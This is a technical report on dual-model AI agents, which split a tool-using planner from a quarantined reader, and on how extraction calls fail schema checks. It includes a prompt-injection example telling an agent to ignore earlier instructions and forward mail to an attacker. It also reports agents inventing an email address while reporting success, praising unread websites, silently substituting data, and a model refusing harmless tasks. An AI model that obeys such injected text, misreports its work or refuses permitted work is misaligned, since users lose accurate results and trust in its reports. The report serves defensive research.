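# Extraction failures of quarantined models in dual-model AI agents

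## How dual-model agents divide planning from reading

A dual-model AI agent divides its work between two language models so that untrusted text cannot control its actions. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and decides which tools to use. The other, the quarantined model, reads the emails, web pages and files, has no tools, and only returns values. The agent learns about those texts only through the returned values, so a failure to return the right ones can ruin a task even without an attacker.

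In this report, an AI agent is a language model that can use tools, which are software functions such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or booking a hotel. The model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. This repeats until the model gives the user a final answer.

### Prompt injection

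A language model receives the user's instructions and the tools' results as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from material to work on. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. An agent that reads this email may follow the attacker's instruction.

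In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the agent will come across it and never talks to the agent. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early description of the attack and demonstrated it against real products, including Bing Chat.

Newer models resist such attacks better, but not completely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites results from the Gray Swan arena, which tested 13 frontier models with 272,000 attack attempts. Every model complied some of the time, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even the lowest rate matters, because an attacker can send a great many emails. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison writes that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

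### The dual-LLM pattern

Even if some injections will always get through, a system can still limit what a compromised model can do. Willison (2023) proposed a design on that basis in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* ("LLM" stands for large language model). It has the two models already described and a controller, which is ordinary software that carries values between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. The controller does so but confirms only that $VAR1 exists, so the planner never receives the email's text. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model. The controller substitutes the real text, runs the quarantined model, and stores the answer as $VAR2. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

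Willison made an exception for cases where the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and then safely show it to the planner. Much of the later work builds on this exception.

In this pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call because the model that reads it cannot make calls, according to the formal treatment in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone decides which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. But an injection can still change the values those actions use. If the plan is to find Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him a document, an attacker who can write in the notes can supply a different address. The agent then follows the plan exactly but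 sends the document to the wrong person.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" in the same article, expecting it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two later systems turned the pattern into working agents, and they differ in when the planner commits itself.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the planner write a whole program before the agent reads any data. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, present this as the dual-LLM pattern taken to its limit. By Willison's account, the program is in a locked-down subset of Python, because language models already write Python well. A simplified program in this style, for a user who wants to accept short meetings that Julia proposes, could look like this:

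```
mail = newest_email(sender="Julia")
meeting = ask_quarantined("Which meeting does this email propose?",
                          text=mail, schema=Meeting)
if meeting.minutes <= 60:
    create_event(day=meeting.day, place=meeting.place)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those tags against security policies, which is how CaMeL handles the problem of Bob's address. Julia's email can influence whether the meeting counts as short, and so whether the last line runs, but it cannot add a line to the program.

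Separating planning from reading means that the planner writes code for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent calls a tool and learns the data's layout by looking at the result. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL agents reached reasonable utility only after they added a full description of the return format to every tool. They report that the original CaMeL evaluation needed the same addition; one of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL. No such description exists for free text such as the body of an email, so the program has to ask the quarantined model and state in advance what form the answer must take.

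FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the planner chooses one action at a time. Each piece of data carries a label, such as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the same result stay visible, so the planner sees more than it does in Willison's version.

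The planner can either send an isolated model a question about a hidden variable, specifying the type of answer, or open the variable and read the contents itself. Opening a variable exposes the planner to whatever is inside and may bar it from later actions, so it should open only harmless ones. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the calendar event if there is one. The planner first queries the isolated model for a Boolean (true or false) indicating whether there is a request, and opens the answer. If the answer is true, the planner requests the event details in a second call and passes them to the calendar tool unopened.

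In principle, a FIDES planner can respond more flexibly to an unusable answer because it gets another turn. A CaMeL program can handle only the cases the planner anticipated when writing it, unless the surrounding system lets the planner write a new program.

### Why the return channel has types

When the planner will see the quarantined model's answer, security is one reason to ask for typed values rather than prose. A quarantined model that has read an injection may return a sentence that is itself an injection, which it cannot do with a Boolean. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let only four kinds of value reach the planner: integers, decimal numbers, Booleans, and choices from a list written beforehand by the designer. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model reduces each customer review to two integers,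 one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.

Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean carries one bit. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a date within a known year carries about 8.5 bits. Forty characters of ordinary keyboard text can carry roughly 260 bits, enough for a short command. A long list of small values could also spell out a message, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists.

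A narrow output type limits what an attacker can pass through the quarantined model, but it doesn't make the answer true. A fake review can still raise a score from 2 to 9. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of misleading content from their threat model.

The other reason for types is that software has to use the values. This is the main reason in CaMeL, where the planner never sees the answer, so a string stored in a variable doesn't endanger the plan. In the program above, the comparison with 60 works if the quarantined model returns the number 45. If it returns "about three quarters of an hour", which a person would understand, the comparison fails and the program stops. Tools also require particular types, so a calendar function that expects a date cannot use "the Friday after next".

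### Schemas and validation

A schema describes the fields, types and limits that a returned value must conform to. JSON Schema is a standard language for writing schemas for JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. A validator is a program that checks data against a schema. An extraction call consists of a question, a piece of untrusted text and a schema.

The `Meeting` schema in the program above might have three required fields. Here is a reply that gets all of them wrong:

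| Field | Rule in the schema | Value in the reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | a calendar date | "Friday" | wrong type |
| minutes | an integer from 15 to 480 | (none) | missing field |
| place | text of at most 40 characters | a 60-character sentence with directions | too long |

Each of these is a schema violation, a returned value that fails validation. Pydantic, a Python library that many developers use for validation, raises an error that lists each problem's location and type, as its *Error Handling* page shows. Two of the three invalid values in the table may match the email, since Julia may well have written "Friday" and given directions. A schema violation therefore does not imply that the model misread anything.

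The strictness of the check depends on its settings. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, used Pydantic in its default mode, which converts types where it can and ignores extra fields. Under those settings, a reply that gives the minutes as the text "45" passes as the number 45. Verma likens a schema to a contract between two software components, except that nobody can correct a language model on the spot, so the software can only call it again.

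Validation checks only the form of a reply. A reply with the date 2026-12-11, the number 45 and the place "Room 4" passes every check above, even if Julia's email proposes no meeting. An invented value is one that passes validation but has no basis in the text. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the schema while the model generates its answer, does not prevent invented values either.

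### AgentDojo and the utility gap

Researchers measure how much this division reduces an agent's usefulness by counting the tasks it completes, and most evaluations of dual-model agents use the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace with email, calendar and files, 21 in the chat program Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. One Slack task is to invite a person called Dora, whose email address is on her website. One banking task is to pay a bill stored in a text file. In both, the agent needs a detail from text that somebody else could have written.

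Each task has a small function that checks the agent's final output and the state of the simulated accounts, then returns pass or fail. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The benchmark pairs user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. The user tasks can also run without any attack, and an agent's utility is the share of them it completes in those runs.

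The utility gap is then a subtraction:

utility gap = utility of the undefended agent − utility of the dual-model agent

If an ordinary agent completes 80 of the 97 tasks and a dual-model agent with the same underlying model completes 70, their utilities are 82.5% and 72.2%, a gap of 10.3 percentage points. Each task is worth about one point. Peters-Gill and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of plus or minus six to nine points for ordinary agents on these tasks, so a gap of three or four points from a single run could easily be due to chance.

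The undefended score also varies between models. In 2024, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks, while Peters-Gill and colleagues measured 88.7% for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 reached only 73.2% in the same experiments because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack. Such refusals can distort the gap between defended and undefended scores while providing little evidence about the design being tested.

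A bigger difficulty is that the gap combines several causes. The benchmark records the same failure whether the planner mixes up its variables, a security policy blocks a legitimate action, or the quarantined model returns something unusable. A pass can also be misleading. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that could not read hidden text, and it still found the price of a New Year's gift by guessing that the gift was the only payment dated 1 January.

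The return step raises three questions: how extraction fails, how much of the utility gap those failures explain, and how much of the loss constrained decoding and retries can recover. The failures include missing fields, wrong types, invented values, and replies that the text doesn't contain enough information. The whole gap was only 6.3 points for FIDES with OpenAI's o1 model and policy checks switched off.

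Few experiments have measured extraction inside a dual-model agent. There is far more evidence on structured output in general, such as the 3,997 generation attempts that Verma analysed, but those came from question-answering pipelines with no split between planner and quarantined model. Applying such results to dual-model agents is an inference, and it is least reliable where the agents differ most from ordinary pipelines. For example, when a reply fails validation in a dual-model agent, the planner may not be allowed to see why.

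## What happens in an extraction call and where it can fail

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison explains CaMeL with this request. The planner's program would look roughly like this:

```
mail = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?",
                          text=mail, schema=EmailStr)
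send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow's meeting",
           body="See you there.")
```

The second statement is the extraction call. `EmailStr` is a Pydantic type that accepts only text formatted as an email address. Even this small call has six steps, and it can fail at any of them.

### The path of one call

The planner starts by writing the question and the schema. No model has read the email yet, so both are based on a guess that the email contains exactly one address for Bob.

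The surrounding software then fetches the email and puts it next to the question. The program can pick up the wrong text at this step. When Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o, the planner sometimes confused variable names, which delayed or blocked tasks. A name that doesn't exist should produce an error, but if the planner uses the name of another email, there is no error, and the quarantined model may give a correct answer about the wrong message.

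In the third step, the quarantined model generates a reply. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes another dual-model agent that, like CaMeL, has the planner write the whole plan in advance. Under its published instructions, the quarantined model must return exactly one JSON object and, if the inputs do not allow an answer, report failure in whatever way the schema provides. `EmailStr` provides no way to report failure, so when the email doesn't give Bob's address, the model has to either break the schema by saying so or fill it with some other address.

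The software next parses the reply, turning the text into data, and validates the result. SPA's schemas must describe an object with named fields, so the model has to return the address in a field rather than on its own. The schema can then include a second field for whether the model found anything, but the model can also make a new error by omitting a field.

If the value passes, the software stores it in a variable with a label. In SPA, the extracted address gets the same low-trust label as the email it came from. Commercial software now stores extracted values in variables too. Microsoft announced FIDES as part of its Agent Framework in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), and it documents a `quarantined_llm` tool with a variable store that keeps the raw text away from the main model.

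Finally, `send_email` uses the address. In Willison's account, CaMeL checks the recipient before sending. It can send immediately to an address that the user's policies mark as trusted, and ask the user to approve an unknown one. The check is meant to stop attackers, but it will also catch some extraction errors. A garbled address is unknown, so the user gets a chance to notice it. But if the quarantined model returns the address of Carol, a trusted colleague whom the email also mentions, CaMeL sends her the reminder without asking the user.

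### Loud and silent failures

Some of these failures are loud, meaning they raise an error, while others are silent and leave the program running with a bad value. We can compare them using a slightly richer schema for Bob's address, with two required fields. The `found` field is true or false, and the `address` field is either an email address of at most 60 characters or null, JSON's marker for "no value".

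| Failure | Example reply | What can catch it | Error raised? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable reply | a friendly sentence, then the JSON | the parser | yes | stops, unless it has a fallback |
| Missing field | `address` without `found` | the validator | yes | stops, unless it has a fallback |
| Wrong type | a list of two addresses in `address` | the validator | yes | stops, unless it has a fallback |
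| Broken limit | an address of 75 characters | the validator | yes | stops, unless it has a fallback |
| Declared insufficiency | `found` is false, `address` is null | a test of `found`, if the planner wrote one | no | takes the "not found" branch, or carries on with null |
| Valid but wrong value | Carol's address, or one that appears nowhere in the email | nothing in the schema | no | sends the reminder to the wrong place |

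Agents respond to loud failures differently. On a schema violation, SPA immediately ends the user's request without attempting a repair or informing the planner. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the original CaMeL has a retry loop around the program, while their own version does not retry. FIDES gives its planner another turn. In all of these cases somebody can find out that the task failed, whereas after a silent failure the agent may report success.

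The same reply can cause a loud failure in one program and a silent one in another, so the division is less clear than the table makes it look. For example, a wrong type raises no error if Pydantic's default settings can convert it. A fallback can hide even an unparseable reply. *BatchDAG* (2026) describes a system for analysing company data whose planner wrapped its JSON in Markdown code marks. The parser failed each time, and the system silently switched to a one-step plan. BatchDAG is not a dual-model agent and the bad replies came from its planner, but a fallback around an extraction call could hide errors in the same way.

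An error message can also be incomplete. When a reply is wrapped in code fences, the parser fails before the validator checks any field. Verma found that many such replies also broke a schema rule, most often a length limit, so removing the fences would not be enough to make them valid.

Declared insufficiency is the case where the planner's choices matter most. Suppose the program skips `found` and passes `address` straight to the email tool. If the value is null, SPA's software checks it against the tool's schema, which requires text, and ends the run, so the error is caught, though late. If the quarantined model had instead put an empty string in a plain text field, the error could go undetected even if the planner had used SPA's test for whether a value exists, because that test treats only null as absent.

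### Faults that begin with the planner

An extraction failure is the planner's fault, rather than the quarantined model's, if a careful person given the same question, text and schema could not return the right value either.

The question may be too vague. "What is Bob's email?" could refer to an address or a message, and the text may mention two people called Bob. The user may have written "Bob from accounts", but the quarantined model receives that detail only if the planner includes it in the question. SPA's planning instructions therefore require every question to be self-contained, with the objective, a description of the inputs and the meaning of each field. They also include a reminder that the quarantined model has no memory of the plan.

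Planners do not follow such rules reliably. Costa and colleagues inspected FIDES runs by hand and found that GPT-4o could write good queries, supply the necessary context and pass on the results, but did not do so consistently. They do not report how often it failed. They also instruct the planner to ask for one piece of information at a time, so getting a report's title and date takes two calls. This keeps each schema simple but adds turns.

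A schema can also reject a good answer. The 75-character address in the table might be Bob's real one, in which case the planner set the limit too low. Verma reports a clearer case from a pipeline that needed identifiers for named things. The schema required 3 to 31 characters, starting with a lower-case letter. For a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but fails because it starts with a digit. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task included no instruction to write it that way. In the same pipeline, one rule about identifiers was missing from the prompt, so the model could get it only from the error after a failed attempt.

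Verma set the schemas before the experiment, whereas a planner in a dual-model agent writes its schema at run time. Poorly fitting schemas are probably at least as common in these agents, though this is an inference.

The planner also needs to know about the tools' outputs, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added return schemas to the tool descriptions. They had to do this for both benchmarks they used: MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

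In one of their published programs, the task needs the names of the sensors on a cooling machine, but the sensor tool returns only a count and the path of a file that contains the names. The program reads the path and opens the file. A planner that didn't know about the path might have sent the tool's reply straight to the quarantined model and asked for the names. The extraction would then have failed or produced invented names because the planner had given the model only a count and a path.

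Peters-Gill and colleagues regard the return schemas as a necessary but modest part of the design, since someone has to write them only once for each set of tools. That seems fair for tools with stable output, but the planner can't learn from a return schema whether an email contains Bob's address.

Sometimes the planner makes no extraction call where the task needs one. In a MultiAgentDojo task, the user wants feedback sent to Dora and Eve about their websites, and Dora needs an invitation to Slack first. In one published run, the planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, constructed Dora's email address from the name of her website and invited `dora@dora-website.com`. The agent reported that it had invited her, although her page gives a Gmail address.

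In another run of the same task, using Peters-Gill and colleagues' more secure design, the program did extract the address. But the planner had written the feedback in advance, without reading either site. The feedback praised Dora's "clean design" and informative content, though the only text on her page, apart from a planted injection, was a greeting line and the address. They present this run as a completed task. A validator would not have flagged the feedback, because no model extracted anything about the sites.

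### A flag that the program never reads

The first appendix to the paper by Peters-Gill and colleagues contains a complete run that shows how a program can lose a declared insufficiency. The user asks for all sensors on the machine Chiller 6 that might be relevant to an overheating compressor. The orchestrator, which is the agent that receives the request, passes parts of the work to two other agents, one that lists the machine's sensors and one that relates sensors to types of failure. Each has its own planner and quarantined model, and Claude Fable 5 plays every role.

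Shortened and with some names changed, the end of the orchestrator's program looks like this:

```
class Answer(BaseModel):
    have_enough_info: bool   # do the tool outputs suffice?
    answer: str              # may be partial, with the gaps stated

parsed = parse_with_ai(query=request_and_outputs,
                       output_schema=Answer)
result = parsed["answer"]
ok = verify_hypothesis("result names relevant sensors",
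                       context=[result, outputs])
if ok:
    complete_turn()
```

`parse_with_ai` is the extraction call. Its schema has a field for insufficient information, so the quarantined model can report a problem without breaking any rule. But the program then reads only the `answer` field. It relies on `verify_hypothesis` instead of the insufficient-information field. `verify_hypothesis` takes a statement and some context and returns true or false.

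If the quarantined model sets `have_enough_info` to false, the validator raises no error, because false is a valid Boolean. The schema requires text in the `answer` field and does not allow null, so the model fills it with an explanation or a partial answer. The program stores that text as the result, just as it would store a complete answer.

If the text names no sensors, the hypothesis should evaluate to false, and the program never reaches `complete_turn()`. It has no other branch, so it neither repeats the request nor tells the user what was missing. If the text names three sensors and adds that data on the others was unavailable, the hypothesis is true as worded, and the program finishes normally. The hypothesis is about whether the answer lists sensors that fit the outputs, and only the flag indicates whether the evidence was sufficient.

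This may do little harm when a person reads the final answer. The schema's description tells the quarantined model to state clearly what is missing, so the warning should appear in the answer's text. The warning is more likely to be missed when the reader is another program. The agent that relates sensors to failures declares the same two fields, reads only `answer`, and completes its turn without any hypothesis check. The orchestrator then tests whether the reply begins with "SUB-AGENT ERROR:". A reply that begins "The mapping was incomplete" passes this test and goes into the orchestrator's own extraction call as ordinary material. After that, only a model reading the text can notice the problem, although a Boolean set to false had already recorded it.

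None of this happened in the published run, which ended with a list of ten of the twelve sensors. However, the agent that related sensors to failures marked the relevance of four sensors as "Unknown", then summarized them as having "uncertain but probable relevance". The final answer repeated the stronger wording. Every value was valid, and a check on whether the answer names relevant sensors would not catch the change.

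In several other AssetOpsBench runs, Peters-Gill and colleagues observed a more serious silent failure, which they call unchecked scope substitution. An agent could not get data for the exact machine or period requested, so it returned data for a nearby one. The program that requested the data carried on because its plan did not account for the substitution.

Other planners do test the `have_enough_info` flag. In the second Dora run, the orchestrator's program invites Dora only if the flag is true and the address is not empty. Otherwise it tells the user it could not find the address and asks for it. The address check rejects both null values and empty strings, because Python treats both as false, whereas SPA's test would let an empty string through.

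The Slack agent in that run handles missing information less consistently. It makes three extraction calls, for Dora's address, her name and the message. If the address or name is missing, the program sets an error message and exits. If the message is missing, the program substitutes a greeting that welcomes Dora to the team, and she would receive that instead of the feedback. The orchestrator's program ignores what the Slack agent returns and records the message as sent, so the user would still read that Dora had received the feedback.

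## How often models break a schema, and in which ways

The most detailed counts of schema violations come from ordinary pipelines rather than dual-model agents. In these pipelines, recent models seldom break a small schema. When they do, the cause is usually formatting, a length limit or a required pattern rather than a missing field. Replies that fit the schema but contain wrong values are much more common.

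### Verma's experiment

Verma put each question through three steps. The model first lists the people, places or organisations in the question and gives each an identifier, then gathers facts about them, and finally writes an answer with a confidence score. Each step has its own schema with three or four top-level fields. The schemas contain fixed lists of options, numeric ranges, a pattern for identifiers, and limits of 250 to 400 characters on longer texts. They also contain rules that link fields, for example that a count must equal the number of items in a list.

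The prompt includes the schema and asks for JSON alone, without code fences. Pydantic checks each reply. If a reply fails, the model gets the error message and up to three more tries. Every reply counts as one attempt, so a complete run takes three to twelve attempts.

In August 2026, Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in 18 configurations, each combining a model, a version of the schemas and a question set. The questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on more than one Wikipedia passage, and FinanceBench, a set of financial questions. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

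### Failure rates by model

These are the results for the main version of the schemas:

| Model | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Most common error (share of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 878 | 66.1% | code fence (72.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 67 | 21.4% | code fence (61.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 40 | 16.0% | schema returned instead of data (72.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 28 | 15.7% | length limit (64.3%) |
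| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 33 | 13.6% | identifier pattern (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 14 | 5.3% | identifier pattern (85.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 13 | 4.9% | length limit (76.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 11 | 4.1% | identifier pattern (72.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 9 | 3.5% | identifier pattern (88.9%) |

The uncertainty ranges of the last four models overlap, so their order means little.

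Across all 3,997 attempts, the failure rate is 28.2%, but no single model has a rate close to that. Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the rate drops to 9.3%. The unweighted average of the nine rates in the table is 16.7%.

One reason is that Verma ran Haiku more often, 166 times compared with 50 to 85 for the others. Pooling by attempts also gives extra weight to any model that fails often. A model that gets everything right adds three attempts per run to the total, while one that needs two tries at each step adds six, three of them failures. On HotpotQA, Haiku averaged 7.96 attempts per run and Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04.

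The pass rate on first attempts avoids this problem. It is also the relevant figure for an agent like SPA, which ends the user's request at the first schema violation. Of 2,896 first attempts at a step, 75.7% passed. Haiku failed all 475 of its first attempts, while the other eight models together passed 90.5% of theirs.

### What the failures were

Verma gave each failed attempt one main label:

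| Error | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reply inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside a length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that does not match the pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unparseable reply | 1 | 0.1% |

Only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used code fences, despite the prompt's instruction not to. Without Haiku, fences account for 41 of the remaining 248 failures, so Haiku accounts for most of the failures in the table's top row.

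Removing the fence repaired only 327 of the 681 fenced replies (48.0%). Among the other 354, the main remaining error was length in 327 (coincidentally the same number), an identifier in 26 and a missing field in one. The repair worked for 37 of 41 replies from Sonnet 5 but only 290 of 640 from Haiku.

Verma also tried firmer prompts with Haiku on HotpotQA. The share of attempts with a fence fell from 49.0% to 33.9% with an emphatic ban, and to 25.0% with examples of the right and wrong format. The prompt with examples barely changed the share of attempts with a length violation, which was 37.8% before and 36.9% after. The share labelled as length violations rose from 14.4% to 22.7%, but that label left out fenced replies that were also too long. The comparison is rough because Verma did not test the prompts on matched sets of questions.

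Many length violations were small. Sonnet 4.6 exceeded a length limit 18 times. Eight of those were notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250, and nine were answers of 417 to 500 characters where it was 400. When Verma raised the limits and validated the same 178 stored replies again, all 18 passed and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

Overruns like these are also hard for a person to spot. Verma labelled 100 failures by hand without seeing the classifier's labels, and disagreed with the classifier on 31. In 18 of those, the validator had reported an overrun that Verma could not confirm from the displayed text.

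The identifier errors came mainly from asking a model to invent identifiers in a prescribed format. All 34 failures of the three GPT-5.6 models in the table happened on first attempts, and 29 were in the first step, where the model invents identifiers. The same models passed all 251 first attempts at the second step, where they copy identifiers from a list.

Only eight replies failed mainly because of a value outside a fixed list, and none failed mainly because of a number outside its range. None of the 2,875 replies that got as far as the check on rules linking fields broke any of those rules.

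### Missing fields and wrong types

In extraction calls, no attempt had a missing field or a wrong type as its main error. The only missing field Verma reports was in an output that also had a code fence.

Both zeros need qualification. In 29 of its 70 first attempts at the final step, GPT-4o returned the schema itself, including the field descriptions, instead of an answer. These replies lack every field the program needs, and an earlier version of Verma's classifier labeled them as having missing fields. The GPT-5.6 models never made this error.

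Pydantic's lenient default settings partly explain the absence of type errors. A stricter validator would probably reject only a few more replies. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with a JSON Schema validator. On ordinary text, GPT-5.4 gave values of the expected type 99.9% of the time.

Missing content was a much bigger problem in one industrial prototype. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes the prototype, which summarized the logs of an industrial shift for the next crew and for compliance software. The model received the whole log and produced the whole summary in one reply. Every reply was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which specified the sections the receiving software needed. Some required sections lacked their subfields, and others contained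 empty lists.

Task size may explain some of the difference from Verma's result, since each of Verma's steps asked for only a few fields. Microsoft's check was also stricter than an ordinary schema, because it rejected empty lists. JSON Schema accepts an empty list unless the schema sets a minimum length, and sometimes an empty list is the right answer.

That was a large part of the problem. The developers redesigned the system so that ordinary software copied every value in the log, and the model only sorted and classified records. On 15 synthetic logs, 47% of the summaries then met the contract. The logs that still failed all contained no system conditions, so there was nothing to put in some of the required sections. Compliance rose to 73% and then 100% after the developers had the software add entries recording what it had checked and that it had found nothing. Microsoft's 100% therefore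 reflects the surrounding software more than the model, and the team had not tested the system on real logs.

### Valid replies with wrong values

Verma checked only the form of the replies. Other benchmarks compare the values with known answers, and there the error rates are far higher.

Singh and colleagues built 5,000 tests from HotpotQA passages. Each test consists of a text, a question and a schema, the same three parts as an extraction call. GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of the individual values matched the reference answer exactly, and only 48.6% of the replies were right in every field. GLM-4.7 had the highest share of matching values, at 83.0%.

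Results were worse on 115 meeting transcripts, where GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 86.9% of the time and 18.0% of the values were right. In one transcript, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". Any schema that accepts "15 to 35" as text would also accept "25 to 35".

However, these figures overstate how often the models were wrong. Singh and colleagues gave no credit for "United States" where the reference answer was "American", or for correct items in a different order. One of their example schemas has a free-text field for the model's reasoning, where an exact match is unlikely. When they gave partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score on the HotpotQA passages rose to 88.7%. They estimate that about 3% of the reference answers for those passages contained errors before they corrected the ones they found. They switched off the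 models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the scores. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, has its own model in the ranking.

Emails are closer to what a quarantined model typically reads. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested models on 995 messages such as support tickets, sick-leave requests and conference registrations. With the schema and an example in the prompt, GPT-4o returned a usable but imperfect reply in 473 cases. Of these replies, none lacked a field, 9.3% lacked a value, and 96.4% contained a wrong value.

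Missing fields were common only in very small models. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, left out a field in 36.8% of its 790 imperfect replies, compared with 1.2% of 601 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Wrong values remained common even in the 70-billion-parameter version, which returned at least one in about half of all tests.

As in the previous benchmark, some of those wrong values were probably harmless. The schema for support tickets asks for a detailed description of the problem, and Tenckhoff and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a wrong value, though such differences matter little in text that a person will read. GPT-4o scored 0.96 out of 1 on their more forgiving measure, which gives credit for similar text. Small differences matter more in a field such as an email address, where one wrong character misdirects the message.

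Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, found a similar gap when GPT-4o mini extracted fields from synthetic invoices and complaints. Of 1,194 replies that passed the schema, automatic scoring flagged 642 as less than fully correct, though nobody had yet reviewed the flags by hand. The validity rates are harder to interpret. Without an agent framework, the model's replies passed the schema in 33.3% of extraction attempts in the main run, but every time in a small follow-up across all the tasks. The main run repeated each test three times, so a rate of exactly one third looks more like a fault in two of the repetitions than a property of the model.

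### Longer replies and harder documents

With much larger schemas, even getting a valid reply becomes difficult. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Only 107 of 210 replies were valid. All 42 attempts failed on company financial filings, which had the 369-field schema.

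Of the 103 failures, 41 were empty replies and 31 contained an extra comma. Another 20 occurred because Anthropic's software rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. The remaining 11 exceeded the limit on input or output length. Most of these failures were therefore not schema violations in the narrow sense, because the program received nothing it could validate.

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the length of the reply matters more than the length of the document. The credit agreements averaged 137 pages, but their schema had only 13 fields, and the OpenAI and Google models returned valid JSON every time and got between 81% and 87% of the fields right. The research papers were shorter and their schema had only 16 fields, but some of those fields were lists of more than 100 citations, and only 39% of the replies were valid.

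Their overall score has the same weakness as Verma's pooled rate. Across all models, 4.6% of fields passed, but 84% of the fields came from financial filings, and none of those passed. Without the filings, the pass rate is 28.0%. Among valid replies alone it is 72.9%, though that excludes the documents on which the models failed completely.

Newer systems do much better on standard documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many now score above 95% on most older benchmarks. It therefore introduces 100 harder documents, with features such as diagrams, unusual terminology and rules for interpreting the text. (The benchmark extends a different ExtractBench from the one by Ferguson and colleagues.) The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 working as a coding agent, extracted 61% of the documents without an error, and GPT-6 Astra extracted 59%.

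Zhang and colleagues work for a company that sells extraction software. They deliberately chose tasks that few or none of their trial systems could complete perfectly, so the 61% is not an estimate for ordinary emails. It also comes from an agent that could run code and go back to the document repeatedly. A quarantined model without tools can do neither on its own.

### How far this applies to quarantined models

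None of these experiments used a quarantined model, and some differences in setup suggest that quarantined models should break schemas less often. Their schemas are usually small, especially in FIDES, where the planner asks for one piece of information at a time. Verma also relied on the prompt alone, whereas an agent that enforces the schema during generation should produce few or no code fences.

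Numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list are the safest types to show a planner, and they also caused the fewest violations. Unlike free text, they have no character limits or identifier patterns to break, the rules that caused most of the failures other than code fences.

Other differences could make failures more common in dual-model agents. The researchers could revise their schemas before the final tests. Verma recommends basing length limits on the lengths that models produce, and Zhang and colleagues looked for fields that many systems got wrong, since shared errors can reveal unclear instructions. A planner that writes its schema at run time cannot use either method.

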